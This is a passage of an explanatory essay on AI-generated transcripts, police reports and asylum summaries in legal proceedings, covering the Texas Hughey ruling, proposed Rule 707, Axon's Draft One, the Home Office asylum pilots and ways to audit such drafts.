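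When Hughey planned three more depositions of this kind, Reddico asked the trial court to stop them and to bar the first transcript. It relied on a Texas statute requiring a certified shorthand reporter to report "all depositions conducted in this state", with some exceptions, and didn't allege any errors in the transcript. The trial court agreed. The Court of Appeals, Ninth District of Texas, declined to intervene in *In Re Patrick Hughey v. the State of Texas* (2025), pointing out that Hughey could still play the video to the jury and had two months to hire a certified reporter to transcribe it.

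Chief Justice Blacklock's opinion in *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026) overturned the ban. Texas procedural rules let a party record a deposition without a stenographer and use a written transcription of the recording as freely as a stenographer's transcript. The Texas Supreme Court held that neither the rules nor the statute requires or forbids any particular way of transcribing such depositions. Lawyers can use "any reliable means of their choosing".

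The Texas Supreme Court's ruling opens the door to more AI, as ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) says, but the court expressly didn't decide whether Skribe's method is reliable. A judge can still reject a bad transcript, and according to Blacklock, a lawyer who intentionally or recklessly uses a materially wrong one risks severe sanctions. An opponent can also ask for a certified reporter to transcribe the recording again, which the judge may order for good cause. The use of AI alone isn't good cause, so the opponent has to show that the transcript or the method behind it is unreliable.

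That burden seems fair when both sides have the video and can afford to review it. It is heavier for a party who can't pay someone to listen for hours, though being able to challenge the method may help. If the software transcribes a witness's dialect badly, her lawyer could present test results from similar speakers along with the errors in her own transcript.

### Drafts of a court's own hearings

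Clement and Robinson (2025), of the National Center for State Courts, put court operations and evidence under separate headings in their slides *Artificial Intelligence in State Courts*. The distinction is useful for transcripts. In *Smith*, the software transcribed a recording that one party brought to court. A court can also use software to transcribe its own hearings, and the transcript may then become the official record on which an appeal depends.

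Courts have practical reasons to try machine transcription. The speech recognition company Speechmatics cites a 2025 survey by the National Center for State Courts in which over 70% of respondents reported staff shortages in the past year. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) reports that the Center has since studied AI transcription and found both benefits and risks, with easier access to transcripts among the hoped-for benefits. In England and Wales, a transcript of a criminal trial can take weeks and cost a victim hundreds or thousands of pounds. New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reports that the government has commissioned research into whether AI could produce transcripts faster and more cheaply.

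In a published test, Ireland's Courts Service ran its AI transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country, partly to see how well it transcribed strong accents, and staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports 585 word errors and an error rate of 2.2%. Those figures don't quite match, since 585 errors in 30,000 words would be just under 2%. Poor audio caused more trouble than accents did.

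An error rate of 2.2% is good, but a five-hour hearing at 150 words a minute contains 45,000 words, so the transcript would have about 990 errors. Judges and staff in the Irish service's pilot will use the transcripts to find passages quickly and, sensibly, are to check the text against the audio before relying on it.

An Ohio court goes further and turns its machine drafts into official transcripts, but only after a staff member has read each one while listening to the recording. "Nothing is certified straight from AI," Judge Andrew Ballard told Court News Ohio. This is much better than no check, but a draft can prime the person checking it, as happened to the linguists in Harrington and colleagues' study.

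### How accurate court reporters are

A certified court reporter in the United States usually writes on a small machine, pressing several keys at once so that each stroke stands for a syllable, a word or a stock phrase. Software converts the strokes into English using a dictionary the reporter has built up. The reporter then corrects the text and certifies that it is accurate. The basic national certificate requires 95% accuracy in tests at up to 225 words a minute. Unlike software working from a recording, a reporter can also interrupt when a witness mumbles or two lawyers talk at once.

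The court reporters' professional association, NCRA (2024), opposed the use of AI in Ohio courts, arguing that "care, custody, and control are lost". It cited Alex Murdaugh's murder trial, where prosecution and defence both complained about digitally produced transcripts. The association's members stand to lose work, and one trial is weak evidence about software in general. Still, a transcript that a named person answers for has an advantage over one from a program that nobody has checked.

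But certification doesn't guarantee accuracy for every speaker. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), Taylor Jones, Jessica Kalbfeld and colleagues had 27 Philadelphia court reporters transcribe recorded sentences of everyday African American English. The reporters got about 83% of the words right, below the 95% their certificates required. About 60% of the sentences were completely correct, and roughly 31% of the transcriptions changed who did what, when or where. The reporters paraphrased the sentences correctly about a third of the time.

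One speaker said, "He don't be in that neighborhood," meaning that he isn't usually there. A court reporter wrote, "We going to be in this neighborhood." In a criminal case, that error could turn evidence that a man is not usually in a place into evidence of a plan to go there.

The reporters heard the sentences out of context and couldn't ask anyone to repeat them, so they might do better in a real hearing. But a reporter who confidently misunderstands a witness has no reason to interrupt. The study didn't test a speech recogniser on the same sentences, so it can't show whether software would have done better or worse. It does show that a person's ability to check a transcript is limited by how well they know the way the witness speaks.

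### What appeal judges can't hear

Suppose the factory narrator testifies in a lawsuit about the fire. A lawyer asks whether the foreman locked the door, and after four seconds she answers, "It was usually shut." Even a perfect certified transcript probably won't show the pause, because reporters don't normally time silences, so this answer looks as prompt as the one she gave about her date of birth. The transcript also omits her tone, and it records her hand movement only if somebody describes it aloud, as in "Let the record show that the witness is reaching for a handle."

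American appeal judges usually work from that transcript. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that they should defer to the trial judge about which witnesses to believe, because only the trial judge can observe "variations in demeanor and tone of voice". Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar point about sentencing in 2023, writing that much can depend on "a quivering voice, a change of inflection" or "a moment's hesitation" (quoted by the courtroom recording company For The Record).

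Demeanour may not help people much in judging honesty. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 documents on lie detection and found that people correctly told lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An appeal judge who can't see a witness may therefore be missing little of value. Tone is much more useful for working out what someone *meant*. Berg had to decide whether Smith was asking or telling, not whether he was sincere.

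A recording would let appeal judges hear testimony for themselves, and Kentucky's trial courts have used video as their official record for decades. If a stenographer makes the only record, nobody can go back and listen, whereas an automatic transcript starts from audio that the court can keep. But equipment can fail, and the people who run it can make mistakes. The ABA Journal describes a trial in Cleveland where the court didn't switch on its audio system until cross-examination had begun. The appeal court couldn't review the case properly and ordered a new trial.

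### Does proposed Rule 707 cover transcripts?

Federal courts have no special rule for AI evidence, though a committee of judges and lawyers has drafted one. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness. If the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony. That standard requires it to help the court, rest on sufficient data and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft exempts "basic scientific instruments", according to Law360.

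The draft rule stalled in May 2026, when the committee decided not to advance it. The committee had voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for public comment until February 2026, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference for the autumn to gather more views, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

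The law firm Proskauer expects the rule to extend to all litigation that involves algorithmic outputs, which would include transcripts. Bloomberg Law reads it more narrowly, as covering only output that amounts to an expert's opinion, and this reading fits the wording better. Someone who testifies about what she heard on a clear recording is normally an ordinary witness, so a plain transcript of that recording would probably fall outside the rule. The rule is more likely to cover machine translation, because translators often testify as experts. It is also more likely to cover software that identifies a speaker from the voice or labels a witness "reluctant".

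Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the legal scholar Andrea Roth has suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". A lawyer could argue that every automatic transcript is such a conclusion, because a speech recogniser infers which words the sound contains. Most judges probably wouldn't read the phrase that way.

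Two existing rules matter more for now. Rule 1002 generally requires the original recording when a party wants to prove what the recording contains, with exceptions such as lost originals. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Neither rule requires a judge to listen to a passage that nobody has questioned. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, examines what might follow if the committee repealed Rule 901(b)(9).

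### A procedure for lawyers and judges

1. **Keep the original audio**, with any video, until every appeal is over. Both sides need a copy early enough to use it, and a defendant in jail needs a way to play it. The party that made the transcript should also disclose the software, its version and its settings, including whether it removes hesitations.

2. **Mark every page of an unchecked transcript as unverified.** The label has to follow any quotation into other documents. Social workers in Britain already use AI transcription, and Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning of "significant risks" for family courts. If a social worker copies a misheard line into a report without the label, a judge has no reason to doubt it. Police reports drafted from recordings carry a similar risk.

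3. **Listen to every passage on which a ruling turns.** The listener should start before the question and, if possible, write down the words before looking at the transcript. This should be someone who knows the speaker's dialect or language. If the listener can't make out a word, the checked text should say so.

4. **Listen to some parts whatever the transcript contains.** If the software had turned "attorney" into "a turn", a search for "attorney" would have found nothing. In a police interview, the defence should hear the whole of the rights warning and its aftermath, any consent to a search and any confession. In a deposition, it is worth hearing all the questions about the main disputed fact.

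5. **Note pauses and intonation where the sides disagree about them.** An entry such as "pitch rises on the last word" is enough. Whether the witness was being evasive is a matter for the lawyers' submissions.

6. **Let both sides challenge the text.** They can submit corrections with times, and the judge can play any passage they can't agree on. If it remains unclear, a jury can have both versions. American judges commonly tell jurors that the recording is the evidence and the transcript only an aid, which is good advice for lawyers too.

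For the factory lawsuit, the record of one disputed passage might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unverified machine text | "I did see him lock it. It was shut. It was usually shut." |
| Text checked against the audio | "The foreman, um, I think he locked... no. I didn't see him lock it. It was shut. [4.0 seconds of silence] Well, it was usually shut." |
| What both sides accept | The checked words and the length of the silence |
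| The survivors' reading | She believes he locked the door and is reluctant to accuse him |
| The factory's reading | She began to guess, then corrected herself |
| What the judge should hear | The recording from the start of the lawyer's question to the end of her answer |

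## Checking police reports and asylum summaries drafted from recordings

A judge who doubts a transcript can play the recording, but many decisions never reach a judge. A prosecutor may choose a charge after reading a police report, and an asylum caseworker may form a first impression of a refugee from a short summary. Language models now draft many of these reports and summaries, so the officials who read them have to worry about omissions and phrasing as well as misheard words.

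Officials rewrote people's words long before software did. Portelli wrote in 1981 that Italian trial records didn't contain what witnesses had said. The judge dictated a version in legal jargon to the clerk, and Italian procedure gave no legal value to a tape recording or even to shorthand. Police also wrote their own version of what people told them after the killing in Terni that so many workers misdated. Their report begins "According to verbal information taken", and nobody can now hear those conversations. Today's officials usually have a recording, which makes an AI draft much easier to check than those Italian records, but somebody still has to compare the two.

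### From body camera to signed report

The best-known American tool is Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon. Software transcribes the sound from an officer's camera, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains that Draft One uses only the dialogue and doesn't process the video. If an officer sees a knife on a table and doesn't mention it, the draft won't include it. Axon's product card, *Draft One*, suggests that officers narrate details during the encounter or afterwards. Narration fills some gaps, but if an officer says "he's reaching for something", the draft can include it even if the man wasn't reaching.

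In Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), a sergeant demonstrates the next steps. The draft contains prompts for missing details, such as what a suspect looked like, and the officer has to fill in or delete each one before continuing. The officer then copies the finished text into the department's database. By default, the report ends with a statement that the officer has reviewed it, believes it matches their recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy. A department can reword or switch off this statement.

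Draft One logs who used it, when, and with which recordings, but it wasn't saving the original draft when Park Record described it. A defence lawyer who finds a false sentence in the signed report therefore can't tell whether the software or the officer wrote it. EFF concluded that there is no meaningful way to audit how officers use the tool.

### Is it faster, and is it accurate?

Police chiefs mostly want these tools for the time they save. Axon (2025) credits Draft One with saving 2.2 million minutes on over 100,000 reports, or about 22 minutes each, and bases this on a survey of users. One department's own trial showed a 61% saving on reports that used to take 24.6 minutes, which is only 15 minutes. The same post gives a 67% saving for the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, while an Axon testimonial from that department, cited in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, puts it at 82%.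 The Heber City police chief, Parker Sever, told the local radio station that an hour's report now takes about ten minutes, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). (The city helps to fund the station.)

*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered randomised trial of Draft One with 85 patrol officers, found that the tool didn't save time. Proof News attributes this to officers still having to check and correct the draft and enter data. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found that it didn't save time. The trial covered one medium-sized department and an early version of the product, so it can't rule out savings elsewhere. It is still better evidence than a survey, because people are poor judges of how long they would have taken without the software.

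There is less evidence on accuracy. In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 92 police supervisors 80 reports to rate, without telling them which ones were written with Draft One. The supervisors could identify the AI-assisted reports no better than chance, and they approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the technology, quotes Adams's estimate that the difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

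These ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how well it matched the footage. The supervisors rated six qualities, and if those were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant by luck. But the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. Axon commissioned its own study by 24 outside experts and reports that Draft One did better on terminology and coherence and about equally well on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. It doesn't list accuracy among these results. Neither study had someone check the reports against the footage and count the errors.

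### The frog and the errors nobody laughs at

In December 2025 an AI program wrote that a Heber City police officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, according to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. The story spread widely, including in Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). In late October, Sever had already told the city council about a West Jordan police report in which an officer turned into a frog because *Harry Potter* was on, Park Record reports. Either the same kind of error happened twice, or the story changed in the retelling.

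Anyone who reads the draft will notice a frog that came from the television. Dialogue from a crime drama would have been more dangerous, because a line such as "he hit her first" fits a domestic violence report. Transcription errors would also fit if the software misheard "didn't" in a resident's "I didn't see him" or dropped "I think" from "I think he pushed her".

Even an officer who was there may not notice such things, because the draft can change what the officer remembers, as David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, warned in the Park Record article. The officer may then testify sincerely to something only the software reported. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested a version of this with 432 people. The participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence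 incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which for some of them contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Looking actively for errors, or watching body-camera footage, largely prevented this. The effect could be smaller for officers, who attended the incident rather than reading about it, but the remedies are easy enough to use anyway.

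Sever answers such worries by saying that a supervisor has to check every report for accuracy and that the records department often sends reports back. Those checks existed before AI and will catch a missing address or an obvious contradiction. But a supervisor who wasn't there and doesn't watch the footage can't know that "he hit her first" came from the television.

The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County tried a stricter check, a Draft One setting that puts obvious errors into every draft and makes deputies remove them before they can continue. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told Park Record that the office considered the setting essential, but that it made the time savings less impressive. The office dropped the tool after a 90-day trial. Heber City had the setting off, and Sever hadn't known it existed. Some of the time these tools save may therefore be time that officers would otherwise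 spend checking the report.

### Laws on labels and drafts

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a disclosure label on every page of an AI-generated police report. Departments must also keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. If the software discards the draft, the department has to save a copy some other way. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer and requires the author to certify that they have checked the report for accuracy, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the draft.

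A label warns the reader but doesn't improve the report. Fluent Nonsense's blog post *the paperwork revolution* calls it a reasonable first step that does nothing about accuracy or about officers who sign reports they didn't write. The retention rule is more useful because it lets a lawyer see what the officer changed between the draft and the signed version.

Some prosecutors have gone further than legislators. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it wouldn't accept narratives written with AI help because it feared that an officer could unknowingly certify something false. It thought such reports might become reliable later. A refusal like this protects defendants only if officers disclose that they used the software, so prosecutors also need a rule requiring officers to label these reports.

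### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Asylum transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, so it is easy to see why the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, wanted a summarising tool. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in units chosen because they were available. It supports the main results with rather small numbers:

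| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster | Times that caseworkers logged themselves, in 334 cases with the tool and 95 without |
| 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete | Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it |
| 77% of users said it helped them understand a case quickly | 26 survey replies, so about 20 people |
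| 42% thought it gave the right amount of information | About 11 people |
| 23% weren't fully confident in the summaries | Apparently the same survey, so about 6 people |
| No effect on the quality of decisions | A sample of decisions; the size isn't given |

The last result is the weakest because the specialists removed the faulty 9% of summaries before any caseworker could rely on them. The pilot therefore tested decisions made with summaries that had passed an expert check. Since the full rollout in April 2026, caseworkers have received most summaries without that check.

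Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first review. Of 56 examined at a second review, 30 failed, which is about 15% of the original 203. If the sample was random, the 15% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The specialists' marking rules make this more worrying. Illingworth found that a summary fails only if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary, so the two failure rates aren't directly comparable, and the live rules look more lenient about omissions.

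Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries, a figure that assumes one summary for each of an estimated 70,000 cases. The objection is statistically weak, because 203 random summaries estimate an overall rate about equally well whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000. It is stronger as an objection about protection, since nearly every summary went out unchecked. A sample of 203 is also too small to compare groups. Open Rights Group pointed out in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that nobody had published a breakdown of the pilot's errors by nationality, language or case complexity, which is still the most important gap.

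The Home Office relies on caseworkers to notice problems and report them to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth says the inbox received seven reports in four months. If even a few per cent of the summaries were faulty, caseworkers missed or didn't report most of them. The pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript, which makes errors harder to trace. Some caseworkers said this was why the summaries saved little time.

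Ministers say caseworkers still read all the evidence, and a spokesperson said the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that its summary replaces that reading. That goes a little too far, because a reader who knows the outline of a case can get through 50 pages faster without skipping any, and users described the summary as a refresher. But nobody has measured how much of the transcript caseworkers read with and without the tool, so neither side can show that it is right.

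Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers have no duty to compare the summary with the transcript. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group in March 2026 warned of "a significant risk" that caseworkers who rely on summaries will overlook relevant evidence. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations. By late October, the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing the next year's inspections, but hadn't committed to an inspection.

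### Why a small inconsistency matters so much

Many refugees have no documents and no witnesses, so the interview is most of the evidence. Caseworkers judge it partly by whether the account is detailed and stays the same each time it is told. A wrong month can count more heavily against a claimant without documents than against one who can show an arrest warrant.

Psychologists have good reasons to distrust this test. Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees twice about the same events and published the results in the *BMJ* in 2002. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had little reason to invent anything, yet discrepancies between their two accounts were common, especially in peripheral details. Among refugees with high levels of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies were more common when the gap between interviews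 was longer, and asylum claimants often wait a long time between interviews. The study shows that honest people give inconsistent accounts, although it was small and can't show that any particular inconsistency is innocent.

Hesitation is also hard to interpret. In 2007 Diana Bögner, Herlihy and Chris Brewin studied 27 refugees and asylum seekers who had been interviewed by the Home Office. Those with a history of sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information and more dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from what is happening. A caseworker could easily mistake either for evasion.

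A summary that omits a claimant's uncertainty can make her seem to contradict herself when she has been honest. Suppose a claimant says, "They came to the house in March, I think. It was still cold," and the summary has "Police came to her house in March." At her appeal she says April. Anyone comparing the summary with her new evidence sees two conflicting dates, but she had offered the first only as a guess. Certainty inflation is therefore especially harmful here. The model can also hide a real conflict that the caseworker should have asked about. For both reasons, a summary should keep the claimant's hedges next to each date, with a reference to the transcript, and leave any judgment about consistency to the caseworker.

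### Testing the drafts and the people who review them

Every check below is easier if the agency keeps the first draft, along with the recording, the transcript, the prompt and the software version. Comparing drafts with signed reports takes little work, and an officer who changes nothing in 50 drafts in a row may not be reading them. Before opening a draft, the officer should also dictate a few sentences from memory, to record what they remember before the software can influence it.

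The next step is to compare a random sample of reports or summaries with the audio, looking for omissions as well as errors. For asylum summaries, this means checking the recording where one exists, not just the transcript. The sample from each group has to be large enough to compare failure rates between groups. With 100 summaries from each of two language groups and a failure rate around 15%, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Roughly three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, so a state body would probably have to do these checks for them.

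A sample of drafts shows how often the software goes wrong, but not how often a reviewer notices. To measure that, an agency can plant errors, as Draft One's setting does, but include plausible ones:

| In the recording | In the planted draft | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon plays in the next room | The officer turns into a frog | Whether anyone read the draft |
| "I didn't see him lock it." | She saw him lock it | A lost negative |
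| "He was there, I think." | He was there | A lost doubt |
| A neighbour describes a threat | The victim describes it | A change of speaker |
| "I asked for a doctor." | Nothing | An omission |

Reviewers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. It is safest to plant the errors in copies of closed cases. If an agency uses open cases, a second person has to keep a list of the errors and remove any the reviewer missed before anybody acts on the report.

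The result also gives a rough estimate of the real errors that remain:

real errors present ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose the agency plants 60 plausible errors in the drafts, and reviewers catch 24 of them, or 40%, while also correcting 50 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the drafts originally contained about 125 real errors (50 / 0.4), and 75 remain. The 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the number remaining could be anywhere from about 45 to 130. If the planted errors are easier to spot, more real errors remain than estimated, so a test that planted only absurd errors, like the frog, would be very misleading.

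None of these reviewers knows the story as well as the person who told it. Asylum claimants can already correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth quotes the minister, Anna Turley, as saying that they aren't specifically told about the use of AI. Before deciding a claim, the Home Office could send the claimant the summary in a language they understand and ask what is missing and which dates were only guesses. This would require translation and cause some delay. Claimants might also add new facts, which the caseworker should record separately, with the date. The caseworker should also check any disputed passage against the recording. Police could similarly read back to a victim or witness only the lines that report what that person said. The woman who told an officer "I think he pushed her" would hear "he pushed her", and could object before a prosecutor read it.
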